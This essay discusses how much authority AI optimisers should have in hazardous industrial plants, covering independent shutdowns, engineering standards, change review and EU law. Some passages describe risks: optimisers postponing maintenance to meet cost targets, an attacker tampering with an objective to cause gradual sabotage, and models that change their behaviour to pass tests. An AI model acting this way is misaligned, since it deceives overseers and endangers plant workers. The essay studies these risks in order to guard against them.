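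Koelemij also distinguishes capability, which is how well a system can predict or optimise, from authority, which is what it may change. In his view, authority creates the decisive risk. A system that predicts a reactor's behaviour perfectly but can only give advice may mislead an operator, while one that sets the reactor's temperature can overheat it directly. He would let AI optimise, advise and coordinate, but not change trip settings (the values at which a shutdown acts), alter shutdown logic, suppress safety functions or bypass safeguards.

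Capability probably matters more than this suggests. With the same six setpoints to adjust, a stronger optimiser will find profitable but damaging combinations that a weaker one misses. But authority is much easier to check, because an engineer can list every setting a program can write to but can't list everything a capable model might do with those settings.

Koelemij also argues that an attacker who altered an optimiser's data or objective could sabotage a plant without causing an immediate shutdown. The optimiser could move setpoints gradually, postpone maintenance and lower the priority of alarms, and each change might look reasonable. He gives no example of this happening. From the control room, it would look much like an optimiser using up the safety margin without any tampering. A shutdown system that doesn't depend on the optimiser protects against both.

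### Independence in a furnace

An independent shutdown has its own thermometer, controller and fuel cut-off valve. Suppose the furnace runs at 597 °C and the control thermometer starts to read 25 °C too low. The controller keeps the reading at 597 °C, so the true temperature climbs towards 622 °C. A shutdown set to cut the fuel at 610 °C will do so only if it has its own thermometer, because the control thermometer still reads 597 °C.

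A shutdown that shares even one part with the control system can lose most of its benefit. In the earlier furnace example, an independent shutdown kept accidents to about one in 1,000 years. If one control failure in ten also disables the shutdown, accidents rise to about one in 92 years.

The same reasoning applies to settings. Koelemij's rule covers the shutdown itself, but an optimiser could also weaken protection by widening its own limits or delaying an inspection. One possible division of access for the furnace is:

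| Setting | What the optimiser can do | Who else can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature setpoint, within an approved range | Change it | Operators |
| The approved range, the back-off and the price of wear | Read it | Process and integrity engineers, after a review |
| Alarm settings and priorities | Read them | Process and safety engineers, after a review |
| Inspection dates | Propose an earlier date | Inspectors |
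| Shutdown temperature, logic and bypasses | Read them | Safety engineers, using separate equipment |

An instruction in a prompt or a company policy can't enforce the restrictions in this table. Many safety controllers have a physical key that staff must turn before anyone can reprogram them. The key protects the controller only if staff turn it back afterwards. In 2017, malware called Triton reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, where staff had left the key in the programming position.

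The network can provide another barrier. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and eight partner agencies, advises plants to send data out to an AI system without giving it a permanent connection back in. That works for software that forecasts or advises, but a closed-loop optimiser needs a connection back in, so engineers have to restrict it to the setpoints the optimiser may change.

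### What a shutdown can't stop

The international standard IEC 61511 covers safety instrumented systems, which are the sensors, logic and valves that bring a process to a safe state. It generally rules out sharing a part between the control system and the safety system if that part's failure would both upset the process and disable the shutdown, unless an analysis shows that the remaining risk is acceptable. It also sets four levels of reliability, the second of which requires a shutdown to work more than 99% of the times it is needed.

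Engineers choose the level using an assumed rate of demands. As in the earlier furnace example, an optimiser can make that assumption wrong by running closer to a limit, without changing the shutdown. IEC 61511 requires companies to compare actual demands with the assumed rate. If the true rate is one in ten years, two demands will occur in the same calendar year only about once in 200 years, so two in one year is a good reason to check what the optimiser has been doing.

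Slow damage may never place a demand on the shutdown system. A furnace tube run at 637 °C (910 K) instead of 627 °C (900 K) loses almost half its life, but a shutdown set to act at 680 °C will not respond before the tube bursts, and may not respond even then.

The American Petroleum Institute's recommended practice API RP 584 addresses this kind of damage through "integrity operating windows". Specialists in corrosion, operations and inspection agree limits for each piece of equipment and decide in advance how staff should respond when the plant crosses them. For the tube, with invented temperatures, the three types of limit might be:

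| Type of limit | Tube temperature | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Above 660 °C | The operator acts immediately |
| Standard | Above 632 °C | Staff bring it back within a set time |
| Informational | Monthly average above 627 °C | A specialist reviews the tube's remaining life |

These windows suit a plant that crosses its limits occasionally, but an optimiser may run the plant just inside a limit all the time. At a steady 632 °C, the tube never crosses the standard limit but lasts about 73,000 hours instead of 100,000. The informational limit would reveal this, but it only prompts a review. An optimiser needs a binding limit, such as a cap on the share of the tube's life that it can use in a year.

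### Is a new reward weight a change to the plant?

Companies already have a procedure, called management of change, for reviewing alterations before making them. In the United States, the workplace regulator OSHA requires it at plants with large enough quantities of hazardous chemicals. Before changing a process's technology, equipment or procedures, the company must consider the technical basis for the change and its effect on safety, and get it authorised by the right people. Replacing a part with one that meets the same specification is exempt. The EU's Seveso III directive also requires major-hazard sites to manage modifications. Both laws are older than today's learning controllers, and neither explicitly covers changes to the numbers in an optimiser's objective.

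The compressor from the earlier example needs an overhaul after 40,000 hours at normal load. Wear at that load costs $75 an hour, including lost production. A higher load would earn an extra $60 an hour but double the wear, adding $75 an hour in costs, so the optimiser rejects it.

The company then schedules a plant shutdown in four years, or about 35,000 hours. Overhauling the compressor during that shutdown would avoid any extra lost production, so an engineer reasonably lowers the price of wear to $50. The higher load now appears to earn an extra $10 an hour, and the optimiser selects it. But at that load the compressor needs its overhaul after 20,000 hours, or 2.3 years, before the shutdown. The company has to stop production just for the overhaul, so the true price of wear was still $75 and the higher load loses $15 an hour. If nobody brings the overhaul forward, the compressor may also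 fail in service.

Nobody in this example replaced a part, moved a limit or rewrote a procedure. The compressor stayed within its approved speeds and pressures, and operators change its load every day without filling in a form. A critic could fairly add that formally reviewing every adjustment would take so long that staff would start to avoid the reviews.

But unlike an operator's temporary changes, the new price keeps the compressor at the higher load for as long as it applies. It also invalidates the overhaul date, which was based on normal load. Changing the price is as large a change as fitting a part that wears out twice as fast, and it deserves the same review.

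Companies could use an adjustment's effects to decide whether it needs a review. Before the new price takes effect, engineers can run the old and new versions of the optimiser on the same year of recorded conditions, then compare wear, starts and time spent near each limit. Lowering the price from $75 to $70 would change nothing while the higher load earns $60 an hour, so logging the adjustment would be enough. The comparison should also cover other product prices, because the two versions would choose different loads if the higher load earned $72 an hour.

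Retraining can change an optimiser's behaviour even when the objective stays the same. Rebello and colleagues' simulated gas separator, for example, stayed within its limits or went outside them depending on the retraining data. A retrained model is therefore a like-for-like replacement, as a new pump of the same make would be, only if the company has a written specification of how the optimiser should behave and checks that the new version meets it. For a controller that retrains every day, the company could approve that specification once and have separate software restore the previous version whenever a new one fails the check.

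Several advisers recommend some version of this. Koelemij calls for change management for both models and their data sources. *5 AI Trends Defining the Future of Process Safety* (Shah, 2026) recommends treating the introduction of AI as a change, with a hazard assessment and consultation with affected workers. CISA suggests passing recommendations from advisory systems through the plant's existing change process. ISACA, an association for IT auditors and governance specialists, warns against models that data scientists have approved but process engineers have never reviewed.

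### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act is binding, but it may not apply to most plant optimisers. Its duties for "high-risk" systems include risk management, technical documentation, logging and human oversight. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, such as pressure equipment. Machinery will get equivalent requirements under its own law by the later date.

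A system already in service on the relevant date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. A company that installs an optimiser in November 2027 might therefore run it for years without these duties. The regulation doesn't settle whether retraining or a new reward weight is a significant change of design, so the management-of-change question could arise here too.

It is harder to determine whether an optimiser is a safety component. The amended Act excludes software used only for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation from that category, but includes software whose failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte points out in *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* that the second test can cover systems that seem unrelated to safety.

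According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a summary of the European Commission's draft guidelines, the listed use covers an optimiser for a city's heating network only if the network's operator is a designated "critical entity". If it is, the examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* suggest that whether the optimiser is high-risk depends on whether safety systems work independently of it. Software that optimises an electricity grid by forecasting demand is not high-risk, because other systems handle the core safety functions. A tool that predicts maintenance on gas pipelines is not high-risk either, because the existing safety systems remain independent.

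By that reasoning, the high-risk rules would probably apply to the heating optimiser if it could change the settings of a boiler's shutdown, and not if a separate shutdown protected each boiler. This gives companies a legal reason to keep the optimiser separate from the shutdown. But an optimiser that wears out a boiler while saving fuel is doing what its owner asked, so it hasn't failed or malfunctioned, and the duties seem unlikely to cover slow wear. Refineries aren't on the list of critical infrastructure, although AI in their pressure equipment could qualify as high-risk through the product rules.

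These readings are provisional because the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

| Document | Legal force |
|---|---|
| OSHA's process safety rule | Binding in the United States for the processes it covers |
| EU AI Act | Binding, with most high-risk duties starting in 2027 or 2028 |
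| European Commission's draft guidelines | Not binding |
| IEC 61511 and API RP 584 | Binding only where a law, regulator or contract adopts them |
| CISA's joint guidance | Voluntary |

OSHA gives engineering standards some indirect force, because it requires companies to document that their equipment follows generally accepted good practice.

CISA and its partners go further than the AI Act on some points, but their advice is not binding. They write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial control. They advise companies to limit how far AI actively controls equipment without a person involved, and to set thresholds at which a plant returns to conventional control. They also say that humans remain responsible for functional safety.

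### Who owns the objective

Somebody decides that a plant should produce 100 tonnes an hour, that wear costs $75 and that a 1% risk of crossing a limit is acceptable. If these numbers are in a settings file with no named owner, the company ends up following the vendor's default or the last engineer's guess. CISA recommends assigning clear roles to everyone who develops, runs and maintains an AI system, partly to avoid confusion over liability after an incident.

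Lowering a production target should be easier than raising it. A shift supervisor who hears a strange noise from a compressor needs to be able to reduce its load at once, without asking the commercial department. Raising the target can wait until the plant manager and an integrity engineer have both agreed. At Richmond, employees had the authority to stop work but were reluctant to use it, so putting the supervisor's authority in writing isn't enough.

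The decision will depend partly on who pays for the lost output. At the earlier shadow price of $500 a day per degree, running the furnace 9 °C cooler for two weeks costs $63,000. If that comes out of the shift's production bonus, the supervisor has a personal reason not to lower the temperature. The company can instead charge the loss to the whole site, and it can charge wear to the department that benefits from running the equipment harder. Extra wear on the furnace tube costs $8.80 an hour, or about $77,000 a year, and a production manager who sees that in their own budget has a reason to question the hotter setting.

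The measures of success matter as much as the people. CISA's guidance includes a fictional company that wants AI to predict failures of an industrial generator 30 days ahead. The company's targets are 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and a 10% improvement in equipment effectiveness. The only risk it lists is replacing equipment too early. Replacing it too late is more dangerous, and in the first year a system could meet the maintenance-cost target by postponing work. A measure of the generator's condition, such as the state of its insulation, would make the postponed work harder to hide.

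CISA recommends regular reviews with operators, vendors and managers but doesn't say how often. It makes sense to match the interval to how quickly each measure can change. For the furnace, the schedule might be:

| Measure | How often | When to lower the target or investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Demands on the shutdown, and hours with a safeguard bypassed | Monthly | Two demands in a year, or any bypass without approval |
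| Time above 600 °C | Monthly | Clearly more than the back-off calculation predicts |
| Share of the tube's life used | Quarterly | More than 2.5%, when the plan is 2.2% |
| Wall thickness and hardness | At each inspection | More damage than the model predicted |
| Production target, price of wear and accepted risk | Yearly, and after a change of feed or equipment | Any value that nobody can justify |

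At 637 °C, the tube would use about 4.1% of its life in a quarter, so the third measure would reveal the hotter setting within three months. But that measure relies on a creep formula, and only an inspection can show whether the formula is right for that tube.

### Should the software have more authority?

Operators make mistakes that software would avoid. They get tired, they differ from shift to shift, and some of their habits feel safe but are dangerous, such as overfilling the tower at Texas City. An optimiser applies the same rules on every shift. Koelemij expects systems that consistently outperform people to gain more authority, even at hazardous plants.

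Requiring human approval can itself be unsafe. If a furnace at 597 °C is heating by 2 °C a minute and an operator takes ten minutes to approve a cut in fuel, the temperature will reach 617 °C, past the shutdown setting. Approval can also become a formality. The Darmstadt controller makes a decision every three minutes, or 160 in an eight-hour shift, which is too many for anyone to examine properly. Shah recommends giving reviewers manageable workloads and the evidence behind each warning, so that they don't simply trust the software.

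This is a good reason to let an optimiser reduce firing, or even trigger a shutdown, without permission. It would still be unable to prevent or reset a shutdown. Even the power to shut down needs some control, because one unnecessary shutdown a month from false alarms means 12 extra restarts a year, each of which fatigues the metal and takes the plant through one of its more dangerous phases.

The case for giving the optimiser more authority doesn't extend to the final safeguards. Suppose operators make a dangerous error once in ten years, and an independent shutdown fails to catch one error in 100. The plant would then have one accident in 1,000 years. An optimiser that made a tenth as many errors would reduce this to one in 10,000 years. But if the optimiser also controlled the shutdown, and each of its errors disabled that too, there would be one accident in 100 years, ten times the rate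 with the operators.

An optimiser could justify that role only by being extremely reliable, which is hard to prove. Showing with 95% confidence that a system fails in fewer than one in 100 demands takes about 300 demands without a failure, and a plant with one demand a year can't collect that many. Simulated demands can help, but only for faults that the simulator includes, and retraining may make the earlier results irrelevant. A simple shutdown is easier to assess because engineers can test its thermometer, logic and valve separately and use failure records from thousands of similar parts. Reliability is even harder to prove for general-purpose models. Coldicutt and colleagues question whether reliable assurance is possible when a system's results are hard to reproduce and some models can change their behaviour to pass a test.

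ISACA recommends that a system start by only giving advice and gain authority gradually as it proves reliable, with a tested way to return to manual control. Operators need to practise that return regularly, since CISA warns that those who rely on AI may lose the skills to run the plant without it. Each stage should also last long enough to include an equipment inspection, even if the next inspection of the furnace tubes is two years away.
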